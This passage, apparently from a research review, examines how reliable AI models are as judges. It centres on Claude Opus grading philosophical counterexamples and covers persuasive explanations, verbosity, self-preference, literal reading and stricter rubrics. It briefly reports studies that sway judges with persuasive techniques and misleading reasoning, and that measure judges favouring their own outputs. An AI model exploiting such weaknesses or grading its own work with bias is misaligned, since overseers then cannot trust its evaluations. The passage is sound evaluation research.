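| Reasoning about another item | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plausible explanations reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers by about 13 percentage points and of correct answers by about 11, so their main effect was to lower the threshold for accepting an answer. None of the changes in discernment was clearly different from zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because gains on correct answers nearly offset losses on wrong ones.

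Extra text alone did not have this effect. Filler that referred vaguely to "key visual elements" without supporting any particular answer made the judges slightly stricter. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasive techniques, from expert endorsement to threats, and found that on average they worked no better than a plain justification.

The 13-point average combines very different results for open and proprietary judges. With a plain justification, the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by an average of 21 points for the eight open models but only 1.5 points for the six proprietary models (both averages are calculated from the published results for each judge). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The study included no Claude model and set every proprietary judge to its lowest available reasoning level, so it gives little idea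 of how much an explanation would change Opus's judgments.

### Reasoning that misleads strong judges

An earlier study, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026), included Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its ten judges. The judges saw answers to factual and mathematical questions, either alone or with the answering model's reasoning. On one set of 500 factual questions, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 23% correctly. When it judged its own answers, it passed 58% of them without the reasoning and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fewer of these answers with the reasoning (19%) than without it (43%), because the reasoning helped it find mistakes.

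Reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misled Sonnet too. DeepSeek answered 46% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet accepted 49% of its answers without the reasoning and 70% with it. The next table shows how often three of the judges accepted wrong answers, calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, alone | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, alone | With reasoning |
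|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Sonnet accepted more of DeepSeek's wrong answers and fewer of its correct ones (78% instead of 92%), so its d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4. Good-looking reasoning can therefore make a judge worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as well as lower its threshold for accepting an answer.

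Tu and colleagues made the judges answer without reasoning first, and the judges had to check the facts from memory. A judge of counterexamples has the definition and the case in front of it, so it can check whether the definition covers the case. This should make a misleading explanation easier to catch, although deciding whether the case falls under the concept may still be hard.

### Removing the explanation from a counterexample

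Drucker and Mahowald asked the writing model for a concrete, realistic scenario that the definition would misclassify. They do not say whether the texts that Opus and the human raters graded also argued that the definition failed. If the texts did, Opus and the raters read the same arguments, so those arguments could explain the gap between 60% and 32% only if they influenced Opus more than they influenced the raters.

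Researchers could test this by giving Opus and human raters several versions of the same counterexample. Here are three versions of a failed counterexample to "A library is a building that stores books":

| Version | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Case only | A town library stores books and also lends power tools. |
| Case with a plausible explanation | A town library stores books and also lends power tools. Lending tools has nothing to do with storing books, so the definition misses part of what this library is. |
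| Case with filler | A town library stores books and also lends power tools. Once we consider all the relevant features, a problem for the definition emerges. |

The explanation sounds reasonable, but the definition already handles this case. If explanations like this one lower Opus's threshold for accepting a counterexample more than they lower the humans', the gap between their acceptance rates should shrink when graders see the case without the explanation.

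Opus could grade all three versions of each case in separate conversations. A human rater would remember the case, so each person should see only one version. The experiment would also need more than sixty counterexamples, because with sixty, a 13-point effect would change only about eight verdicts.

### Length, fluency and confident tone

Drucker and Mahowald suggest that language models may treat the length of a definition or counterexample as a sign of quality, which researchers call *verbosity bias*. In chains written by a mix of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy, as Opus rated it, stopped improving after the second repair. Verbosity bias could explain why the models kept adding words, but Drucker and Mahowald do not test this.

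Opus's ratings are some evidence that it does not strongly prefer long definitions. As the definitions grew, its accuracy ratings stayed level and its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. But if the definitions were getting worse, a preference for length could have kept the accuracy ratings level. Opus might also treat long counterexamples differently.

Newer models tend to rate longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then score and rank all the answers. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight and a score 0.59 higher on a scale from 0 to 5, after adjustment for the author and the order of the answers. The longer answers may have deserved their higher ratings, since completeness was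 one of the five grading criteria. Physicians had not finished their own review, so there were no human ratings for comparison.

Padding a text with redundant words is a cleaner test. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two summaries of the same document and, in a separate test, rewrote one in a more assertive tone. Each change raised the share of verdicts favouring the altered summary by about 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the increase was 8 to 14 points. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

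Evidence from larger models suggests that a confident tone does not sway judges. Cai and colleagues tested judges including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the amount of rhetoric in an explanation was unrelated to how far it swayed them. On university-level proofs, heavy mathematical formatting also explained very little of the variation in scores. The idea that a confident style made Opus more lenient is therefore still a conjecture.

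Tu and colleagues tested fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. Putting the same statements at the end had much less effect on both. They conclude that fluency helps to persuade judges. But irrelevant facts are also a fair reason to doubt an author, so the experiment tests coherence more than style.

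To isolate the effect of style on judgments of philosophical counterexamples, researchers would have to write brief, padded, hesitant and assertive versions of each case without changing its facts. Padding needs particular care because extra details can improve a counterexample. Suppose the definition is "A library is a building that stores books for people to borrow" and the proposed counterexample is a café with a shelf of novels. If the padded version adds that customers may take the novels home, the café meets the definition without being a library, so a counterexample that failed in the short version works in the padded one. The padding should therefore only repeat what the short version contains, and a person should check that all versions describe the same case.

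### How self-preference is measured

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. How often a judge prefers its own answers is not enough to measure this, because the best writer in a group should win most comparisons. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other seven judges also ranked its answers about second on average, so much of that high ranking was deserved.

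Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that this measure can still mislead. A model gives most of its wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it probably judges other answers to those questions badly too. If a model can't tell which of two solutions to a hard problem is right and picks at random, it will choose its own wrong solution half the time, which looks like self-preference even though authorship made no difference.

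Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with the same correct answer, but replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On one multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the judges were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and larger judges tended to retain more self-preference.

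Hard items could create the same illusion with counterexamples. When a definition has many exceptions, it is hard both to write a good counterexample and to spot a bad one. Opus might accept its own failed attempt, but it might accept one by GPT-5 just as readily.

Opus also wrote the repaired definitions. It will accept too many counterexamples if it favours the ones it wrote, but too few if it favours its own definitions and so finds fault with them less often.

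### Conflicting results on self-preference

Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every judge they tested. They compared different judges' rankings of the same answer, so that the quality of the answer could not affect the result:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A lower rank is better, so a positive value means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places. The judges did not know who had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the bias. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference.

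The pattern looks different when measured by score bias, which is the model's score for its own answer minus the average score from the other judges.

| Judge | Rank bias (places out of eight) | Score bias (scale from 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
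| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly, so score bias reflects both self-preference and general strictness.

Rank bias has a different weakness, in that its maximum depends on how highly the other judges rank a model's answers. They gave Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its rank bias could not have been much above 1.0 even if it had always ranked itself first. Its bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so it does not show that Opus 5 is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

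Scores matter more than ranks for acceptance rates, because a judge can rank its own work higher without accepting more of it. Opus 5's near-zero score bias suggests that it would not pass many more of its own medical answers than the other judges would. But if Opus 5 usually scores more strictly than the others, giving its own answers scores in line with theirs could still reflect some favouritism.

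Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found no general tendency for models to favour their own answers. Of 20 judges, eight preferred their own answers, nine preferred other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The researchers used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. To correct for a judge's general habits, they subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither answer was its own.

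Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers, consistently choosing them in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, choosing them consistently in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. These results depend on whether the paired answers were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Sonnet's answers, Sonnet may have been right to prefer the alternatives. On deliberately difficult pairs, the two models' scores matched the judgment of a panel of three human experts 79.8% of the time on whether the answers were equal in quality.

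Models may also favour text from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this in four older families of open models. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but that measure had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of the family's answers, so it mostly reflected that quality. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, each family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge.

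Familiar wording may explain much of this. Each token (a word or part of a word) was about twice as predictable to the judges in text from their own model family. When Awuni and colleagues took predictability into account, the estimated preference fell by 61%. This correlation does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, but it suggests that Opus could favour its own counterexamples because they contain the kind of text it would write, even without recognising them as its own.

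None of these studies tested Opus 4.5 on its own writing. Some other Claude models favored their own answers and some disfavored them, and the effect for Claude on university-level proofs was close to zero. If self-preference raised Opus's acceptance rate by only a few points, as in the four open families, it could explain only a small part of the 28-point gap.

### Why 36% and 21% do not settle the question

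Opus accepted 36% of the counterexamples from its own chains and 21% of those from other models' chains. Self-preference could cause this difference, but the two sets also differed in several other ways.

| | Opus's own chains | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in random alternation |
| Counterexamples graded | 1,200 | 1,800 |
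| Steps sampled | All of the first 10 | 15 of the first 50 |
| Accepted overall | 36% | 21% |
| Accepted at the first step | 69% | 48% |

Good counterexamples become harder to find as the definitions improve, and by the end of the mixed chains Opus accepted only 9%. Because the mixed sample includes these late steps, its overall rate would be lower even if all the writers were equally good. The published figures for the mixed chains are also not quite consistent. Drucker and Mahowald report acceptance rates of 16.7% with history and 18.0% without it, both below the overall 21%.

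The first step gives a fairer comparison because both kinds of chain start from the same human-written definitions. The gap there is 21 points, so the longer chains cannot be the whole explanation. But the writers still differed in ability. Drucker and Mahowald think that Opus probably wrote better counterexamples, and that switching between models may also have done some harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are older and weaker than Opus 4.5, so a fair judge would probably accept fewer of their attempts.

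To separate ability from self-preference, researchers could have Opus, other models and philosophers write counterexamples to the same definitions. Opus would then grade them all, as would a panel of people who did not know who wrote each one. If Opus's counterexamples were better, the panel would accept more of them too.

The most useful figure would be how often Opus accepts counterexamples that humans reject, broken down by author. In the existing data, Opus accepts 47% of such counterexamples when it wrote them itself. If the rate were similar for equally weak counterexamples by GPT-5 or a philosopher, there would be little sign of self-preference, but if it were only 30%, authorship would probably matter. Comparing failed counterexamples that target the same definition would help to rule out the effect of hard items that Roytburg and colleagues describe.

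Another model could then reword Opus's counterexamples without changing the cases. If Opus accepted fewer of the reworded versions, familiar wording would partly explain its leniency. If it accepted just as many, the leniency would more likely come from the cases themselves and from how Opus applies the concepts they test.

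## Different readings of the definition and the concept

Opus and the human raters may have disagreed because they interpreted the task slightly differently. A grader has to decide how literally to read the definition, how widely to apply the concept, and how much an exception must matter before it counts.

### Three choices that change a verdict

The invented cases below all use the definition "A library is a building that stores books for people to borrow." Each case depends on only one of the choices.

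| Choice | Case | Why one grader accepts it | Why another rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How literally to read the definition | The town's library occupies the second floor of the town hall | One floor is not a building, so the definition excludes this library | "Building" obviously covers rooms in a building, so the definition includes it |
| How widely to apply the concept | A charity fills an old shop with drills and ladders for people to borrow, and calls it a tool library | It is a library, and the definition excludes it because it has no books | It is a library in name only, so the definition rightly excludes it |
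| How much a case must matter | One village keeps its lending library in a cave | A cave is not a building, so the definition has an exception | Nobody needs a definition of "library" to cover caves |

The graders agree on everything else. In the last case, for example, both graders think that the cave contains a library and that a cave is not a building.

A literal reading tends to produce more exceptions of every kind, and so does counting trivial ones. A wide concept favours only counterexamples meant to show that a definition is too narrow. Suppose someone lets the neighbours borrow novels from a garden shed, and the shed meets the definition of a library. A grader with a wide concept of a library will reject this counterexample because the definition is right to include the shed, while a grader with a narrow concept will accept it because the definition is too broad. So if wide concepts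 explain Opus's leniency, most of its extra acceptances should be "too narrow" verdicts. The graders recorded this distinction, but Drucker and Mahowald publish only the combined rates.

One of the sixty items defined accusing as "to say someone did something wrong" and offered as a counterexample a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five human raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the remark was an accusation that the definition already covered. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong. If leaving the milk out is wrong, the mother's remark fits the first reading but not the second. Two raters who both consider the remark an accusation can therefore disagree about the counterexample just because they read the definition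 differently.

Raters could accept a case and give it an importance score of 1, for "trivial edge case", which should have kept trivial exceptions separate from failed ones. But one of the "invalid" verdicts covered unrealistic or irrelevant cases, and a rater might have chosen it for a far-fetched exception. If Opus gave low importance scores to most of the 19 items that it accepted and the human majority rejected, that would suggest it was accepting exceptions that people dismissed as trivial.

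### Refuting a statement exactly as written

Opus's explanations almost always quote particular clauses of the definition, as one would expect from a literal reader. This is weak evidence that Opus reads literally, though, because a charitable reader who has to justify a verdict will also quote the text. Opus also departed from a literal reading when it rejected the case of the rural neighbour on the grounds that two miles can count as close.

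Models sometimes refute statements on technicalities. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers to prove or refute. The models proposed 70 counterexamples, some of which were trivial objects, such as a one-point graph or a one-element group. Some answers included the claim that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", followed by changes to the wording that would rescue it.

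The prompts asked the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. The models could suggest repairs, so they seem to have had some idea of that intention. Missing context cannot be the whole explanation, because 49 of the 70 counterexamples came from the first attempt, when the model had the full paper. Still, Jenne and colleagues used other instances of the same models to judge whether a conjecture was merely misstated, and no expert checked these judgements. The models were also searching for counterexamples, so an easy refutation let them finish the task. A model that only grades counterexamples does not have this incentive to read a conjecture literally.

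A model judge might also be lenient because it evaluates only the text it is given. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) used a large Qwen model to grade 50 chatbot replies to dangerous requests. One criterion, scored from 1 to 5, was how well a reply used a recognised psychological strategy, such as de-escalation. On this criterion, the model's scores averaged 0.56 points higher than one human rater's and 0.94 points higher than those of another, a doctoral student in psychology.

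Barmina and colleagues suggest that the human raters compared the replies with psychological theory in general, while the model judged only whether each reply was reasonable given the user's short message. They did not test this explanation, and they leave open which standard is better. The two human raters agreed poorly with each other on this criterion, with a kappa of 0.20. A model that judged counterexamples in the same way would compare the case with the definition's wording, while a philosopher might also consider what the definition was clearly meant to capture.

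### Letter and spirit in the application of rules

Research on rules comes closest to directly testing literal reading. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people and four models short stories about rules such as "No dogs permitted", which a restaurant introduced to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. A customer with a badly behaved monkey violates the purpose but not the wording. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each character had broken the rule.

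The models' ratings depended on both wording and purpose, as people's did. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in stories that were already online and 2.8 points in newly written ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old stories and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Wording therefore affected the models' ratings about as much as people's, or somewhat more. In a later experiment with four newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the models' average ratings correlated strongly with people's (median 0.91).

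Another of their experiments suggests that one Claude model was much more literal than people. The models had to answer yes or no, and were told either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds first. People in an earlier study had faced real time limits of this kind. The table shows how much more often each group said that a person had broken the rule when the person violated only its wording than when the person violated only its purpose. The differences are calculated from the published figures.

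| | After a delay | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42 points | 9 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74 points | 71 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 points | 8 points |

Claude 3 Opus judged the rule broken in 89% to 98% of cases that violated only its wording, and in 18% to 24% of those that violated only its purpose. Gemini was no more literal than people. So models differ in how literally they read rules, and at least one earlier Anthropic model strongly tended to read them literally. But Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024 and may be a poor guide to Opus 4.5. The cases also stated each rule's purpose, whereas a reader of a definition has to work out what its author meant.

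It is therefore still a hypothesis that Opus accepts more counterexamples because it reads definitions more literally than people do. To test it, researchers could give Opus and human raters the same counterexample with two versions of the definition, one loosely worded and one that spells out the intended meaning. For the library in the town hall, the second version would say "a building or part of a building". If the hypothesis is correct, the gap between Opus's and the raters' acceptance rates should be smaller for the second version.

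### Definitions that sound like generalisations

"A game is an activity done for fun" has the same grammatical form as "A duck lays eggs", which is true even though male ducks lay no eggs. Linguists call sentences like the one about ducks *generics*. They describe what is typical of a kind and can be true despite exceptions. A grader who reads the definition of a game as a generic will not think that one joyless poker player refutes it. All five human raters accepted that counterexample, so they evidently read this definition strictly, but they may have read others more loosely.

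Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, cite earlier findings that language models tend to turn generics into universal claims and have trouble with exceptions. A judge with this tendency would accept as counterexamples many exceptions that people tolerate. In the paper's own tests, however, 12 models behaved more like people, weighing how common a property is against how distinctive it is, though less clearly than people do. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do, because carrying malaria sets mosquitoes apart from other insects. They reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most are.

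The models' ratings depended most on whether they considered the statement factually true. When six small models explained why they rejected a generic, they tended to object that it was inaccurate or claimed too much. This fits a stricter attitude to exceptions, but no model in the study was asked to treat the sentences as definitions.

### How widely models apply a concept

The make-believe case is the clearest sign that Opus applied a concept more widely than most raters did. Four of the five raters thought make-believe without rules is not a game. Opus called it "widely recognized as a type of game" and appealed to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Opus's claim was about the word "game", so reading the definition less literally would not have changed its verdict.

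No known study compares how widely models and people apply the concepts on Drucker and Mahowald's list, but research on other concepts suggests that agreement depends heavily on the concept. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared how people and models assigned 28 categories, most of them emotions, to texts. The correlation between people and models was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the model, but only 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Agreement tended to be higher for emotions that the wording of a text makes obvious. If philosophical concepts vary this much, Opus could agree with people about "neighbour" but apply "game" or "accuse" differently.

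Yes-or-no questions may make such differences look larger. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), which discusses using models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms, leading models' judgements correlate somewhat with people's, but the models can still give implausible answers when forced to choose yes or no. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that even the best of 21 models fell short of the human ceiling in rating abstract concepts. That study concerns what people and models associate with a concept, which can differ even when they agree about which cases the concept covers.

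### What the LMCA experts disagreed about

People's verdicts, like Opus's, may depend on how they read the definition and understand the concept. The experts who rated objections for LMCA recorded why they disagreed. Cooper and colleagues found that large differences arose mostly because the experts had interpreted the position or the objection differently, or because they disagreed about how much detail an objection needs to refute a position. Some disagreements were about substance, such as whether a line of argument was basically correct. Others came from mistakes, such as misjudging what share of an objection was true.

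The experts also disagreed about whether a position had already taken an objection into account. One position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts rated the objection 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 overall. A rater may think it adds little, since anyone who proposes moving households presumably knows that this overrides their choice. Another may think that the position needs to answer the objection and does not. Similarly, a rater may reject a strange counterexample to a definition because they think the author obviously never meant the definition to cover it.

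Hours of discussion brought the experts' ratings closer together. Their average distance from the final group average fell from 0.08–0.13 to 0.06–0.07. The experts had agreed not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, so it is less likely that they were just giving in to the group.

Careful rereading may have helped as much as the discussion. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, which reduced their average distance from the final group average from 0.12 to 0.08, although that average includes her own final ratings. She could also consult model ratings while rechecking, but these seemed to help little compared with the rereading. Drucker and Mahowald describe no rechecking or discussion by their five raters, so some of the raters' rejections and acceptances may be slips or misreadings that they would have corrected on a second look.

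Three large disagreements remained. One was about the housing objection, and another was about a position that the experts still interpreted differently. The third was about an imagined case concerning freedom, and is the closest to a philosophical counterexample. The case was used to object to the view that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The objection is that it seems strange to call a person born without legs free to walk, but a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk. The experts rated this objection 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and still disagreed about how convincing the intuition was.

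Across the dataset, differences in interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences in intuition. This may not be true of counterexamples to definitions, which nearly always depend on an intuition about a case.

### Whether philosophers are expert judges of cases

Drucker is a philosopher and three of the other human raters were graduate students in philosophy, so treating the panel's verdicts as the standard largely assumes that philosophical training makes people better judges of cases. Philosophers have argued about this since experimental philosophers began surveying ordinary people's intuitions about thought experiments. The surveys found that irrelevant factors influence answers, and some experimental philosophers concluded that philosophers should not treat their own intuitions as evidence either. The usual reply is that philosophers' expertise makes them less prone to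 such influences.

Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, distinguish three versions of this reply:

- Philosophers have more practice with thought experiments, so they know which details matter.
- They know more about the subject, such as ethics or knowledge.
- They are better at using what they know about a concept to interpret a description.

The third skill matters because philosophical cases often separate things that normally go together. In a Gettier case, the reader has to remember that a justified true belief is true only by luck. A reader who misses this will judge a different case from the one the author intended.

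The strongest evidence against the first two versions comes from experiments on philosophers. Fischer and colleagues review eight studies, all on ethical questions, and all found that irrelevant factors or biases influenced philosophers' intuitions. In two of them, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the cases affected expert ethicists' judgements of moral dilemmas as much as it affected other people's. Neither asking the experts to reflect nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effect.

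Some evidence also suggests that philosophers have expertise in judging thought experiments. In a study of six thought experiments from outside ethics, philosophers' judgements were significantly closer to the textbook answer than other people's in three of the six. But textbooks record what philosophers think, so agreement with a textbook is at best indirect evidence of accuracy.

In their own experiment, Fischer and colleagues asked academic philosophers and psychology students how plausible various sentences were. The philosophers were better at using conceptual information, but they were about as prone as the students to the *linguistic salience bias*, in which a word's most familiar associations influence readers even when the context rules them out. For example, a reader might keep thinking of rotting flesh while reading about philosophical "zombies", which look and behave exactly like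 ordinary people.

The results give some reason to trust philosophers to read a complicated definition carefully, but less reason to trust their intuitions about the case. But the evidence of bias comes mainly from moral dilemmas, and may not apply to concepts like neighbour, weed or sandwich. Researchers could test this by having the same raters and Opus grade the sixty counterexamples again in a different order.

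### Wittgenstein and Suits on games

Some disputed counterexamples may have no correct verdict, even for an ideal judge. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games and ball games have in common. Many involve winning and losing or have more than one player, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it is not trying to win, and patience has only one player. Wittgenstein concludes that no single feature makes them all games. They have overlapping similarities, like family members who share build, eyes or walk in different combinations. People can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a particular purpose, but the ordinary meaning of the word does not include one.

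Bernard Suits replied in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games do have something in common. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole more easily by carrying it there. The rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because they make the game possible.

If Wittgenstein is right, any strict definition of "game" has a genuine counterexample, so a judge that keeps finding faults with such definitions may often be right. But a particular counterexample can still fail, and borderline cases such as make-believe may have no correct verdict. Suits's definition requires rules, so it seems to support the four raters who said that make-believe without rules is not a game. But anyone who thinks it is a game will treat it as a counterexample to Suits, so his definition cannot settle the disagreement.

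Drucker and Mahowald do not assume that any of their 20 concepts has a single accurate definition, though one of them is more hopeful than the other that such definitions exist. They assume only that reasonable people largely agree about which cases a concept covers. This is enough to judge clear cases like the poker player, but it does not determine the correct verdict when reasonable people disagree.

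### When greater permissiveness is an error

Opus accepted more counterexamples than the human raters did, and the data show this whether or not the raters were right. To call the extra acceptances errors, one needs an argument that they were wrong by some standard other than the raters' votes. Researchers could start by dividing each verdict into three questions and putting them to Opus and to people separately:

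1. Does the definition, as its author meant it, include this case?
2. Is the case an example of the concept?
3. Would the exception matter to someone who used the definition?

The first question often has an answer that everyone can check. If Opus says that a clause excludes a case, and both sides agree after rereading that it doesn't, Opus made a mistake. When the clause is ambiguous, the researchers can agree on an interpretation first. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested rules for AI behaviour on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. A panel of model judges agreed more often after ambiguous rules were rewritten or the judges were told how to interpret them.

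To answer the second question, researchers could show a larger group of competent speakers the case and the best reasons on each side. If nearly all of them still denied that make-believe without rules is a game, that would be a good argument that Opus misapplied the word. If they split evenly, neither verdict would be an error. Some terms divide people for principled reasons. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions understand differently. Philosophical schools may likewise disagree about what counts as consent or knowledge.

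Whether an exception matters depends on what the definition is for. A law that funds libraries may need a definition that covers a library in a cave, but a dictionary definition can leave it out. A judge that counts every exception is wrong only if its instructions or the task's purpose require ignoring trivial ones.

Allowing for more than one reasonable verdict can also change which judge looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared the usual ways of choosing a model judge with a method that allows for several correct ratings of the same item. The judge chosen with the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen with the new method.

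Researchers can also find some of Opus's errors without a human standard by checking whether it contradicts itself. Suppose Opus accepts make-believe as a counterexample to one definition because it is a game, then accepts it as a counterexample to a broader definition because it is not a game. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, whatever the correct account of games. Human raters can also contradict themselves, so a fair comparison would test them too.

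## Making a model judge stricter

Researchers can make a model judge stricter by changing its instructions, combining several judges, or requiring a higher score for acceptance. All three can lower the acceptance rate, but only some help a judge tell good items from bad ones. Most of the evidence is about judging mathematical proofs, and none is about judging philosophical counterexamples.

### Strict instructions and marking schemes

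The simplest change is to tell the judge to be strict. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using 435 competition proofs written by three models and scored from 0 to 7 by experts. The judges received a correct solution and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn or lose points. The strict instructions were to penalise any departure from the scheme, while the flexible ones allowed credit for valid alternative approaches.

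| Judge | Average score minus experts', flexible | Strict | Rank agreement, flexible | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Rank agreement is 1 if the judge and the experts rank each problem's proofs in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores by about a third of a point but made their rankings slightly worse. The judges therefore became stricter without getting better at telling stronger proofs from weaker ones, and o3, which had matched the experts on average, became too harsh. The stricter rubric in *QEDBench* also changed verdicts only slightly.

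Giving o3 the correct solution and the marking scheme helped more. Without them, it scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, and its rank agreement was 0.44. Most of the excess was on bad proofs, with those that the experts gave 0 to 2 points scoring 1.7 points too high. Good proofs scored 0.8 points higher with the extra material than without it. The material therefore helped o3 tell good proofs from bad ones by moving their scores further apart.

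In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write its own marking schemes. To grade a proof, the model finds the most similar correct solution, breaks that solution into its main ideas, divides seven points among them, and then scores the proof. The table shows weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

| What the judge used | Proofs from two 2025 olympiads | Proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad |
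|---|---|---|
| The proof alone | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| A similar correct solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| A correct solution and a marking scheme (best version) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The correlation with human scores also rose, from 0.66 to as much as 0.79 on the first set and from 0.60 to 0.73 on the second. The judge had therefore become better at telling good counterexamples from bad ones, as well as stricter.

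A marking scheme may help partly because it gives the model judge the same standard as the human graders. In Ma and colleagues' study, the experts used the same schemes as the model judges, and o3 became less accurate when given a different scheme for the same problem. A philosopher who wrote a marking scheme for counterexamples would likewise pass on a particular view of the concept to the judge.

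Marking schemes can also mislead a judge. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that experts gave 0 out of 7. Kimi K2.5 gave the proof an average of 0.7 over 16 attempts when it saw only the problem and the proof, but 7 every time when it also had a correct solution and a marking scheme. It credited each item on the scheme separately, even though the first step of the proof was wrong and the later steps depended on it. The paper reports the same problem in smaller models such as Qwen3-8B, but not in larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

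### Repeated grading and ties

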